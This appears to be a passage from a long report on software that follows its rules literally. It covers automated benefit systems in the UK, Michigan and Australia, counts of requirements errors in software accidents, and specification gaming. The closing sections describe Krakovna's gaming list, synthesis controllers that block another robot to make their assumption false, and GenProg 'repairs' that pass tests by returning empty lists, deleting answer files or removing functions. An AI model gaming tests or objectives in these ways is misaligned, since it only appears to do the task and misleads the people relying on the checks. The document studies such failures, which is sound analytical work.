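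The Court of Appeal reversed that part of the decision. Lady Justice Rose concluded "with some reluctance" that the program had applied the regulation correctly. The regulation counted money when it arrived so that a computer could do the calculation. Otherwise, someone would have to judge which period each payment belonged to, because many claimants receive bonuses, or lump sums for jobs that lasted several months.

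She then considered whether the government had acted irrationally by refusing to add an exception. In English law, a decision is irrational if no reasonable authority could have made it, and judges seldom find that a benefit rule meets this test. The department accepted that the effect on the four women was arbitrary and served no policy, but it argued that fixing the problem would do more harm than leaving it.

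The department based its case partly on cost. The computer system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018. One official said that a new calculator able to change assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum cost of solving the problem at about £7.35 million. Staff could correct awards by hand, but each correction would take about an hour and a half. The department also argued on principle that a benefit for millions of people needs clear rules, and that any such rules will disadvantage some people. Automation kept the benefit cheap to run and let awards respond quickly to changes in people's circumstances.

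Rose accepted much of this as a reason for the general rule, but not as a reason to refuse a narrow exception. Anyone can work out years ahead which months end on a weekend. She did not accept that programmers couldn't make the computer detect two roughly equal salaries in one period and move one. The department had amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer", and in 2012 its officials had told a minister that the system might be able to flag large changes in earnings. All three judges agreed that the refusal was irrational.

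In the department's evidence, one official seems to have assumed that employers would follow the tax authority's guidance and report the contractual payday even when they paid early. If they had all done so, the problem would have disappeared for people whose contracts named the last day of the month, though perhaps not for those whose contracts named the last working day. The designers may have relied on contractual dates that many employers did not report.

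### The amendment of 2020

The UK Government's *Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* came into force on 16 November 2020. If two payments of a person's regular monthly salary fall in one assessment period, the department may now count one of them in a different period.

According to the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020), staff would make the change by hand at first, with some system for alerting them. The department therefore began with the kind of work it had told the court it wanted to avoid. The change left out people paid every four weeks. They have 13 paydays a year, so one month has two paydays, but they don't normally have a month with none and so don't lose an allowance.

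Officials also told the committee that some people might be worse off under the new rule. Suppose someone has Johnson's maximum award and allowance but earns £1,500 a month. They would receive about £126 in an ordinary month. Under the old rule, they would have received nothing in a month with two paydays, because an award can't go below zero, and the full £950 in the following month, which had no payday. That is almost £700 more than they would receive over two ordinary months, whereas the same rule cost Johnson £121.

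The department did not apply the amendment to earlier months. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), a hospital records assistant challenged four decisions from 2020 that gave her no Universal Credit. The judge ruled that the old calculation had been unlawful for her at the time too, and ordered the department to decide her claims again.

### How silence became fraud in Michigan

The British program assigned wages that people had actually earned to the wrong month. In Michigan, a program calculated wages for weeks in which a person might have earned nothing, then issued an accusation that the person had hidden them.

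Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' statements with records from employers and other public bodies, and it also reviewed six years of old claims. The federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2019) describes the process in detail, but its description comes from the claimants' complaint, which judges take as true at that stage of a case.

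One of the program's checks used a formula called income spreading, which divided a person's earnings for a quarter of the year evenly over the weeks. If the person had reported no income for any of those weeks, the program flagged the claim as possible fraud.

Suppose a roofer earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter. His employer then lays him off, and he claims $300 a week in benefits for the remaining seven weeks, truthfully reporting no income. MiDAS spreads his $6,000 over all 13 weeks of the quarter, which comes to about $462 a week, and wrongly records that he failed to report income during the seven weeks he was out of work.

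The program then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to his online account. One question was whether he had intentionally given false information to get benefits. Another was why he had believed he was entitled to them, with "I needed the money" among the possible answers. According to the complaint, the form did not include the agency's reasons for suspecting him. He had ten days to reply. Many people had stopped using their accounts years earlier and never saw the form.

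If he didn't reply, MiDAS recorded that he had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. He then owed the $2,100 he had received plus a penalty of four times that amount, a total of $10,500. The agency could collect it from his wages and tax refunds. Until August 2015, staff took no part in these decisions.

An unanswered form is poor evidence of intent, since a person may not have responded simply because they forgot a password. MiDAS also couldn't always detect that someone had answered. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed a form to the agency, where staff scanned it into a filing system that MiDAS couldn't read. An administrative law judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, Government Technology's reprint of a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, describes his case among several others.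 The investigation also found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted data when it moved records from its old mainframe.

Such cases are hard to classify. If MiDAS was supposed to read faxed forms and couldn't, the finding against Gazza came from a defect. If it received no answer and applied the rule for no answer, it followed its rules on the input it had. Both descriptions seem fair. The roofer's case is simpler, because the accusation against him came from correct wage data and correct division.

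In 2023, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, the same appeals court took a milder view of the state's procedures in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* By then only four claimants remained. Their questionnaires had told them they could add a statement, and later notices gave them 30 days to protest. The state took money from them only months or years afterwards. The court gave two agency supervisors immunity because no earlier ruling had clearly made such procedures unlawful. It did not decide whether the forms violated the constitution. The evidence did confirm that failing to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud.

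### What 93 per cent means

Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. The agency later checked 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and reversed 20,965 of them (93 per cent).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had been involved to some degree. It had reversed 6,872 (47.5 per cent) of the 14,454 cases reviewed by May 2017, according to interim results in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

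The gap between 93 and 47.5 per cent doesn't measure how much human involvement helped, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Staff may have caught many of the mistakes, for example by telephoning an employer or noticing a letter in the file. But the agency may also have sent them the cases in which fraud was easier to prove.

Staff also used the averaging rule, which accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in the second group, or roughly 4,900 cases. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging, and the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which employers often failed to do.

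A reversal counted as an "error" shows only that the agency lacked good evidence of fraud. Some of the people it cleared may have worked in weeks when they reported no income. Findings that the agency upheld may also have been wrong, because it was checking its own decisions. Still, a state that accuses someone of fraud has to prove it, and the state could not do so in 93 per cent of the cases in the first review.

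In August 2015, the agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer. It later made that change part of a federal court settlement, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

In a separate state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages, and the state later agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the group included about 3,000 people. The average payment would be roughly $6,700 before any legal fees. The group was much smaller than the number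 of people falsely accused, partly because the Supreme Court had limited it to those from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015.

### A year of wages in equal slices

Benefit claimants in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a program to compare these reports with the annual figures that the tax office holds from employers. The government asked people to explain any mismatch. If someone didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips that might be several years old, the program divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

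A hypothetical casual worker at a fruit cannery earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, or A$15,600 in all. The cannery then closes for the season, and she claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

She was entitled to the full A$550 in each of those fortnights. But the tax office's annual figure doesn't show when she worked, so the program divides A$15,600 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$600 in every fortnight. That is A$500 above the free amount, which reduces her calculated entitlement by A$300 a fortnight and makes a debt of A$3,900 over 13 fortnights. The government often added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the total to A$4,290.

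A worker who earned a steady A$600 all year and reported it would owe nothing, because her average matched her actual income. Averaging goes wrong only when earnings are uneven. People who move between work and benefits usually have uneven earnings, so the government was using averages for the group they were least suited to.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful, because averaged income could not prove that she owed it. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, and in 2020 it promised refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021 and put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to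 the refunds.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. She found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year omitted this advice. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister at the time and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

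Warnings continued from 2017, when members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began setting aside debts based on averages. An appeal by the government would have brought the question before a court, but it didn't appeal and kept using the method in other cases.

The class action reopened because of evidence from the Royal Commission. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

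### Rules that change in coding

In 2008, before any of these three programs existed, the American law professor Danielle Citron described a related problem in her article *Technological Due Process*. She argued that programmers often change a rule when they turn it into code. Legal language is full of exceptions and words that call for judgement, while a program needs exact conditions. Programmers usually have no training in benefits policy, so they simplify, guess, or fill gaps with what seems sensible to them.

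Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system. Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between 2004 and 2007. The system refused food stamps, for instance, to some people with drug convictions whom state law did not exclude. She objected partly on democratic grounds. American agencies normally have to publish proposed rule changes and let the public comment, but nobody outside the Colorado project had a chance to object to the changes programmers made in the code.

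Under this report's test, the Colorado case mostly involves coding errors, because the program's rules contradicted the written law. A caseworker would hardly have noticed these errors, because the program applied its rules consistently and she couldn't read the part of the system that contained the incorrect ones.

Citron's argument doesn't fit Universal Credit well, because the Court of Appeal found that the program matched the regulation. It fits MiDAS much better. A finding of fraud meant that a person had acted knowingly and intentionally, which normally takes some judgement about what that person knew. MiDAS instead checked whether a form had come back within ten days. Citron had recommended that agencies leave such judgements to people.

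She put most of the blame on programmers and on agencies that failed to supervise them, but in Michigan the agency's own staff drafted the questionnaires. In Australia, the law was about income in each fortnight, but the program used an average. Although this looks like a rule that changed in coding, lawyers had pointed out the difference in advance, so programmers can't have introduced it by misunderstanding a policy.

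### A literal program or a policy choice?

Meers sees the Universal Credit case mainly as a choice by the department. He compares its defence to "computer says no", and argues that it was willing to let about 85,000 people suffer solely to keep its computer system coherent. On this view, it makes little sense to blame the program for following its rules literally, because the department knew how the program affected people, could have changed it, and argued in court that it shouldn't have to.

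The other reading has considerable support, at least for the early years. The Court of Appeal found very little evidence that anyone recognised the problem while designing the benefit, and none that the minister had considered it and decided not to act. The result also worked against the government's aims, because it took away an allowance meant to reward work and left some claimants thinking they would be better off without a job.

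Both readings can be right about different years. At first, the program received accurate data in a situation its designers hadn't anticipated. By 2018, when the four women went to court, the department largely understood the harm the rule would cause. By May 2020, when it was defending the rule on appeal, it had more or less decided to accept that harm. The calculation was the same throughout, so no one could date the change by reading the code. Universal Credit therefore passes the test for the period before the department understood the problem, but it is hard to see how it passes afterwards.

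The harm didn't depend on a computer, which gives some support to the policy reading. Lord Justice Underhill, who sat with Rose, remarked that the argument for clear lines would be just as valid in a benefit system without computers. In Michigan, the averaging rule led to thousands of unsupported fraud findings even when staff were involved. A clerk may well question two monthly payslips from one employer, but will still average a quarter's earnings if instructed to. Michigan's computer let the state process more cases, without anyone having to look at them.

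MiDAS passes the test in its first months if the agency wanted to catch people who had really cheated, which is a reasonable but not certain assumption. In 2011 the state passed a law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and also paid for fraud-detection software, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million that year to about $155 million, Michigan Public reported. That gave the state a reason not to look too closely, though it doesn't prove that anyone wanted false accusations. Administrative law judges were throwing out MiDAS findings by the spring of 2014, but the agency let the program continue on its own for more than a year, which is better described as negligence than as a program following its rules too literally.

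Robodebt is the weakest example of a literal-instruction failure. The program divided correctly and people were harmed, so the first two conditions hold. The third is less clear, because some officials knew of the legal advice before the first letter went out, and the government kept averaging after its own tribunal had rejected the method. One could still argue that the third condition holds, because the government wanted to recover real overpayments and false debts defeated this purpose. Most of the ministers who approved the scheme may also have believed it was lawful.

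Opinion on how much officials knew has changed as more evidence emerged. In 2021 Murphy thought the material before him pointed to a blunder, and he cited the saying that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He had not seen the documents that the Royal Commission later obtained. Those documents revived the class action, which accused senior officials of knowingly misusing their power. The government settled in 2025, so that claim never went to trial.

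## Counts of how often the written requirement was at fault

The cases so far can't show how often faulty rules cause software accidents. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has written about software accidents since the 1980s, thinks they are by far the most common cause. Others have tried to count, and they attribute anywhere from 8 per cent to over 90 per cent of failures to requirements.

### Leveson's claim

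Requirements are the part of a specification that states what the software must do. In 1986 Leveson wrote that most accidents involving software come from errors in the requirements. She later went further in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, writing that software accidents almost never happen because a program fails to meet its specification. The program does what the requirements ask, but somebody has misunderstood what it ought to do.

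In one of her examples, a weapons program kept a military aircraft level by balancing the release of bombs and empty fuel tanks. It released them even when the aircraft was upside down, and they dented the wing and rolled off. In another, an F-16's computer raised the landing gear while the aircraft was on the runway, because a test pilot had entered the command and the program had no rule to check for weight on the wheels.

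If Leveson is right, literal-instruction failures are the usual kind of software accident, and checking programs against their specifications will prevent few accidents. But she defines requirements flaws broadly, to include requirements that ask for something unsafe, missing requirements, and unsafe behaviour beyond what the requirements specify. Many programmers would call the last kind a bug, and counting it as a requirements flaw leaves few accidents that could disprove her claim.

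She cites as evidence her own 1995 book and a 1992 paper by Robyn Lutz, who studied software errors at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

### Looking for the 90 per cent

Johnson and Holloway's *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures* quotes a claim that requirements errors cause over 90 per cent of failures in safety-critical systems. The claim comes from Peter Ladkin's 1998 paper on Ariane 501, which credited the figure to "a JPL study that has become folklore" and, less certainly, to Knight and Leveson.

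Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of a program from one specification. They then checked whether the versions failed independently of each other, but did not count accidents.

The JPL study is presumably Lutz's. A 2017 blog review of her 1993 paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, describes the method. Lutz took errors that engineers had found during late testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and kept the 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo that could have had serious or catastrophic effects. The engineers caught all of these before they could do harm. For each error, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness in the project had made the mistake likely.

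In 52 per cent of the Voyager errors and 47 per cent of the Galileo errors, the program had the required function but performed it incorrectly. Lutz found that the main human mistake behind these errors was misunderstanding or not recognising a requirement. Requirements that nobody had identified played a part in nearly half of these errors. So an error that looks like code departing from its requirements, which Leveson says hardly ever causes accidents, can also count as a requirements problem when it is classified by the human mistake behind it.

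Counting every error that involved some misunderstanding might bring the total to 90 per cent, but that would still be a share of errors caught in testing. Lutz's results do support the weaker claim that dangerous errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, while harmless ones more often came from the design phase.

### Thirty-four control systems

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assigned one primary cause to each of 34 real incidents involving control system failure. Its booklet *Out of control* (2003) keeps this analysis from the first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the results: 44 per cent inadequate specification (which works out at 15 incidents), 20 per cent changes made after the system went into use, 15 per cent design and implementation, 15 per cent operation and maintenance,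 and 6 per cent installation.

*What Went Wrong?*, a book about accidents at process plants, opens *Chapter 33. Control* with HSE's finding and then gives an example. A site used its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had an alarm that sounded if the pressure dropped. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm measured pressure correctly, but its designers had wanted to know whether there was any water.

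Specification was HSE's largest category, but its 44 per cent share is far below "almost all". The sample is small enough that moving one incident to another category changes the result by three percentage points. HSE used the incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so it had good reason to leave out puzzling ones. The figure also may not describe software alone, because a control system can fail without containing any.

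Engineers still rely on this count. In 2024, 29 years after the booklet first appeared, the trade magazine IPESearch called it one of the most cited publications on functional safety, in *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems*. The numbers are sometimes misquoted. Johnson and Holloway, in a paper that warns against careless statistics, give HSE's results as 40 per cent requirements, 26 per cent hardware failures, 17 per cent "system use", 11 per cent software bugs and 6 per cent maintenance. Both the categories and the numbers differ from HSE's, and a new edition can't explain the difference because HSE never changed the analysis.

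### Three per cent bugs

In 1994 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie published a study of computer-related accidental deaths worldwide. He divided the causes into physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction, according to a Korean outline of his paper, *MacKenzie (1994), "Computer-related accidental death"* (2018). The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites his later book for the finding that bugs accounted for only 3 per cent.

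MacKenzie's scheme had no category for requirements, so his data don't show how many of the other 97 per cent of deaths were caused by faulty requirements. If a pilot dies because a display misled him, the death goes under human-computer interaction whether or not the display met its specification. MacKenzie also thought his data inadequate, and he found that design flaws were rarely the only cause of a death. The National Research Council says that requirements errors are by far the largest class of problem, but it gives no figure and presents the claim as something software engineers already know.

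The Council makes an exception for security, where most of the reported weaknesses that let attackers into software are ordinary coding errors. This suggests that the kind of fault that causes harm depends partly on whether anyone is looking for faults to exploit.

### Five spacecraft accidents, coded twice

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Leveson looked for factors common to five accidents. She used the official reports, and other sources where the reports had too little detail about how the software was developed. She did not classify each accident as a fault in the requirements or in the code, but she wrote that in most cases the components had worked as specified and their combined behaviour caused the harm.

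All five accidents also appear in a more recent count by Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90 per cent of them in aerospace. NASA teams spent two years collecting the incidents and answering the same questions about each, including whether extra code could have prevented the problem and whether it was a traditional programming error.

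| Accident | Leveson's description | Missing code (Prokop) | Programming error (Prokop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | Specification and design errors in reused software | No | Yes |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Thruster data in English units instead of metric | No | No |
| Mars Polar Lander | Requirements did not describe false signals from the legs | Yes | No |
| Titan rocket with Milstar satellite | Engineer entered a wrong constant | No | Yes |
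| SOHO solar observatory | Errors in changing the software and in operating the spacecraft | Yes | No |

Prokop classifies only two of the five losses as involving missing code, and two as programming errors. Even in Leveson's own descriptions, the Titan and Mars Climate Orbiter losses look more like slips than faithful execution of a bad requirement. Ladkin called Ariane 501 a requirements error, while Prokop classifies it as a programming error, although nobody disputes what the software did.

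Across all 55 incidents, Prokop found missing code in 22, or 40 per cent. Her incident list marks ten as programming errors, or 18 per cent, although her abstract gives 16 per cent. An Amazon outage in 2020 is in both groups. The other 24 incidents involved problems such as wrong data, mistaken commands, or existing code that did the wrong thing. The share of requirements failures in this list is therefore 40 per cent if only missing code counts, and 82 per cent if everything except programming errors does.

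Prokop acknowledges that these judgements are subjective. She thinks more detailed requirements could have prevented many of these errors, but in practice engineers don't write them in that much detail. In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the international date line. She asks whether somebody should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

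### How testing changes the share

Two counts of bug reports described by Johnson and Holloway give much lower figures than Leveson's claim would suggest. Boris Beizer classified more than 16,000 reports from large projects funded by the American government and attributed 8 per cent to requirements. Otto Vinter looked at more than 1,000 reports from seven projects and attributed 24 per cent to requirements. Missing constraints, the category closest to the sprinkler's absent frost rule, made up only 19 per cent of Vinter's requirements problems, or less than 5 per cent of all his reports.

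These results can be compatible with Leveson's, because testing removes some faults more easily than others. Suppose a program starts with 100 coding errors and 10 conditions missing from its specification. Testers compare the program with that specification and find 97 of the coding errors but only one of the missing conditions. The program goes into service with three coding errors and nine missing conditions, so requirements faults have risen from 9 to 75 per cent of the total.

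The figures are invented, but the effect is probably real, since comparing a program with its specification won't reveal a condition that the specification omits. If so, Beizer could be right about bug reports and Leveson about accidents. A high share of requirements faults among accidents would then be partly a sign that programmers had tested their code well.

### Bug or missing requirement?

Johnson and Holloway have another explanation for the gap between Beizer and Vinter. Beizer sorted his reports into several dozen categories and Vinter into nine. An analyst with fewer categories to choose from is more likely to choose "requirements".

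They use an incident from October 2002 to show how much room there is for judgement. A Boeing 717 had just taken off from Launceston, in Tasmania, when the fuel flow to its right engine dropped to zero. The engine's control computer had detected failures in both of its channels, so it removed power from the fuel valve, which sprang shut. One channel had failed a self-check because some unused memory had changed from ones to zeros, and the other had cracked solder joints. The crew landed safely on the remaining engine. Less than three weeks later, the left engine of the same aircraft lost power, apparently for similar reasons.

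Arguably, the programmers wrongly assumed the memory would stay as they had set it, which would make this a requirements failure. But the choice of what to put in unused memory might belong to detailed design, or the fault might lie in the tests that should have caught the problem, and none of these explanations accounts for the solder. The manufacturer changed the memory pattern, strengthened the connections and improved the fault warnings, but none of the recommendations dealt with how requirements were written.

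Hindsight raises the count of accidents blamed on requirements. Johnson and Holloway paraphrase the usual reasoning as saying that engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so they must have failed to capture a requirement. By that argument, almost any accident is a requirements failure. Prokop's list also involves some hindsight, because it collects incidents in which someone could, looking back, have written the software differently.

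### Counting the 737 MAX

People can also disagree about whether an event counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, written after the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the human-factors researchers Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argued that their field thought of automation failure too simply, as a function that breaks down or stops working. Their taxonomy also includes automation whose parts all work as designed but which behaves wrongly as a whole, and breakdowns between automation and the people using it.

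The two crashes killed 346 people, and each scheme classifies the crashes differently. Those in the industry who said that MCAS had not failed would not count them as automation failures. Skraaning and Jamieson's wider definition clearly includes them. Under MacKenzie's categories, the cause could be physical, because the vanes were faulty, or human-computer interaction, because the pilots were trying to counteract the program.

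Prokop counts both Boeing 737 MAX crashes as one incident of missing code and labels it an "unknown-unknown", her term for something a project could not reasonably have foreseen. That label is generous, because a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 about relying on a single angle-of-attack vane.

The wider definition also has a drawback. Johnson and Holloway warn against using requirements failure as a "catch-all", and automation failure could easily become one too. If one category includes every accident in which automation behaved badly, engineers can learn little from a large total about what to repair.

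### The accidents and safe runs that nobody counts

A better classification would not make up for missing data. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson pointed out that American officials recorded every fatal car accident, then around 40,000 a year, but no government agency had the job of recording deaths caused by software. The National Research Council noted that most detailed public analyses come from academics working from secondary sources. Secondary sources can be wrong. The Council's own book says that in the Warsaw accident the software sensed a touch-and-go, a landing followed by an immediate take-off, but the A320's rules checked the shock absorbers and wheel speed and did not test for a touch-and-go. Warsaw is also missing from Prokop's list, although her teams tried to include every incident they could document.

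Even where a register of failures exists, it may record only a small share of them. American officials who surveyed over 1,000 medical device failures in the 1980s found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of only 1 per cent. The FDA later attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software, and traced 192 of those to defects introduced by changes to the software after its release. That count doesn't separate bad requirements from bad code.

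None of these studies counts how often a flawed rule ran without causing harm. Even if requirements faults caused 90 per cent of software accidents, the risk from any one fault could be tiny if thousands of programs have similar gaps and rarely encounter the situation that exposes them. Estimating that risk would require the number of landings, prescriptions or benefit payments that the rule handled safely, and how many of them came close to the gap.

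### Krakovna's list

The best-known collection of specification gaming examples has the same difficulty. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna gathered examples from several existing lists into one public spreadsheet, which she announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She meant the list to be comprehensive and up to date, and anyone can submit an example through a form. It held around 60 examples by 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues wrote about it at DeepMind.

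Krakovna's list of specification gaming includes only examples that are clearly hacks and not just poor solutions, so the specification is at fault in 100 per cent of them. The list therefore can't be used to estimate what share of failures in learned models come from a bad objective, or how many training runs ended without any gaming. People are also more likely to submit an example if it is funny or surprising.

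Krakovna's list also accepts entries about evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants of a design and keep the ones that score best. These can game a score without a learned model. All the entries involve a search for high scores, so the list is a poor guide to whether learning itself matters.

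## Experiments with programs that search but do not learn

The robot arm that flipped its block both searched and learned. Programs that try many options against an objective, without any training, can show whether search alone is enough to produce a loophole. Researchers have been building programs of roughly this kind since the 1970s, though some of them learned more than the usual retellings suggest.

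### A controller that blocks its neighbour

In reactive synthesis, engineers write a logical specification and an algorithm builds a controller that provably meets it. No controller can do its job in every environment, so the specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves this way, the controller does that". The first half is called the assumption and the second the guarantee.

In logic, an if-then statement is false only when the first half is true and the second half false. If a controller's specification says that it must do its job if some assumption holds, the controller can therefore meet the specification by doing the job or by making the assumption false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises the club's owners a win as long as none of his players gets injured. He can keep the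 promise by winning or by injuring one of his own players in the last few minutes.

Their worked example is a controller that receives requests and issues grants:

- **Assumption:** the requests never stop for good, and nobody repeats a request before getting a grant.
- **Guarantee:** every request gets a grant at the next step.

If the controller never grants anything, the assumption fails whatever the environment does after its first request. If the environment sends no further request until it receives a grant, the requests stop. If it sends another without a grant, it has repeated a request too early. Because the assumption is false in both cases, the whole specification is true.

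Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers like this. They gave a tool called slugs a maze with two rows of three cells, connected only through the middle column. The robot that slugs controls starts in the lower right corner and has to keep visiting that corner and the upper left one. A second robot starts in the lower left corner and is assumed to keep visiting that corner and the upper right one, which means it must always clear the middle column eventually. The two robots could take turns using the middle column.

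The controller that slugs built makes the first robot wait until the second has gone up to the top row, then drive into the lower left corner and stay there. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption fails and the first robot no longer has to go anywhere. If the second robot doesn't set off promptly at the start, the first parks in the middle column forever, with the same result.

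People wrote the rules of the maze and the if-then formula. The algorithm used no data or practice runs. It searched the possible positions and moves for a strategy certain to satisfy the formula, and the one it returned did so by making the "if" part false. Blocking and taking turns both count as a win, so the formula did not favor taking turns over blocking.

### Repairing the "if"

Bloem and colleagues describe a partial fix, a stricter reading of the if-then statement. The controller must meet its step-by-step requirements for as long as the environment meets its own. This rules out the controller that never grants anything if it is required to grant each request at the next step, because it fails to do so before the environment has violated any requirement. But if the controller only has to grant each request eventually, the one that never grants anything still passes, because there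 is no step at which it violates that requirement. The goals in the maze are also "eventually" requirements.

Majumdar and colleagues added a requirement, which they call non-conflictingness, that the second robot must always have some way to keep visiting its corners. With this requirement, their algorithm produces the strategy of taking turns. The worst-case computing time still grows with the square of the size of the game.

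Nobody could have added this requirement to the original formula, because that kind of formula can only describe what happens in a run, and non-conflictingness depends on what the second robot could have done. The same sequence of moves can come from a controller that left the second robot a way to its corner and from one that didn't. Once the homeowner thought of frost, she could have fixed her sprinkler by adding one more condition of the kind she had already written. The maze's designers would have had no way to forbid blocking in the language they were using, even if they had thought of it on the first day.

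The repair doesn't help if the second robot breaks down by itself, because the assumption is then false and the specification requires nothing of the first robot. Bloem and colleagues give a similar example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 aircraft arrive at once. If too many arrive, the system can stop serving aircraft altogether and still meet its specification. They reviewed the repairs that researchers had proposed by 2014 and found that each fell short in some respect. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a more modest aid, which computes the positions from which a controller could make its own assumptions false, so that the designer can compare them with what she expected.

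The maze experiment was controlled. Majumdar and colleagues added one requirement without changing the maze or the goals, and the blocking disappeared. But they designed the maze to show the problem, and they do not report how often synthesis tools produce blocking controllers in practice.

### Formulas that pass for the wrong reason

Engineers had already seen a version of this problem in model checking, where a program tests a formula against every state that an existing design can reach. Suppose the formula requires every request to be granted, but a wiring mistake stops any request from reaching the circuit. The formula still passes, in what engineers call vacuous satisfaction, because there is never a request that could violate it.

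Ilan Beer and colleagues, who checked hardware designs at IBM in Haifa, reported in the 1990s that about a fifth of formulas typically passed vacuously the first time they checked a new design. These passes always pointed to a real problem somewhere. A tool can detect many of them by replacing part of the formula with something impossible. For example, if "every request gets a grant" still passes after the tool replaces the grant with an event that can never occur, the original result did not depend on the grants.

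In model checking, a vacuous pass requires a person to have made a mistake in the design, the formula or the description of the environment. A synthesis algorithm chooses the design, so it can create the vacuous case itself. The robot ended up in the wrong corner this way, without anyone making a wiring mistake.

### An empty list is always in order

Most programmers write tests rather than logical formulas, and tests usually leave out more of what a program should do. GenProg, which American researchers introduced in 2009, repairs faulty programs automatically. It starts with a program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes altered copies by deleting, duplicating and moving pieces of the program's own code, then runs the tests on each copy. Copies that pass more tests are more likely to be altered again. GenProg stops when a copy passes every test.

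People wrote the tests, GenProg searched altered versions of the program, and the results exploited whatever the tests didn't check. One of GenProg's creators, Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gave several examples in a conference talk:

- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list.
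- Some tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. The repaired program deleted the file and output nothing.
- A web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users, and the five tests of normal behaviour didn't cover that function. GenProg removed it.
- To catch endless loops, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. Some versions slept forever, which uses almost none.

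Weimer compared program repair to a child who gets into the bath and then points out that nobody mentioned washing. He advised test writers to ask whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass their tests. He said that adding a sixth test in the web server case produced a good repair.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) also includes the story of the deleted file, and adds a detail missing from Weimer's slides. After one candidate deleted the answers, the other candidates got perfect scores too, because the test gave full marks when the file was missing. Weimer co-wrote the collection, so both versions are first-hand.

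### GenProg on 105 bugs

GenProg's creators had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked these repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only two bugs.

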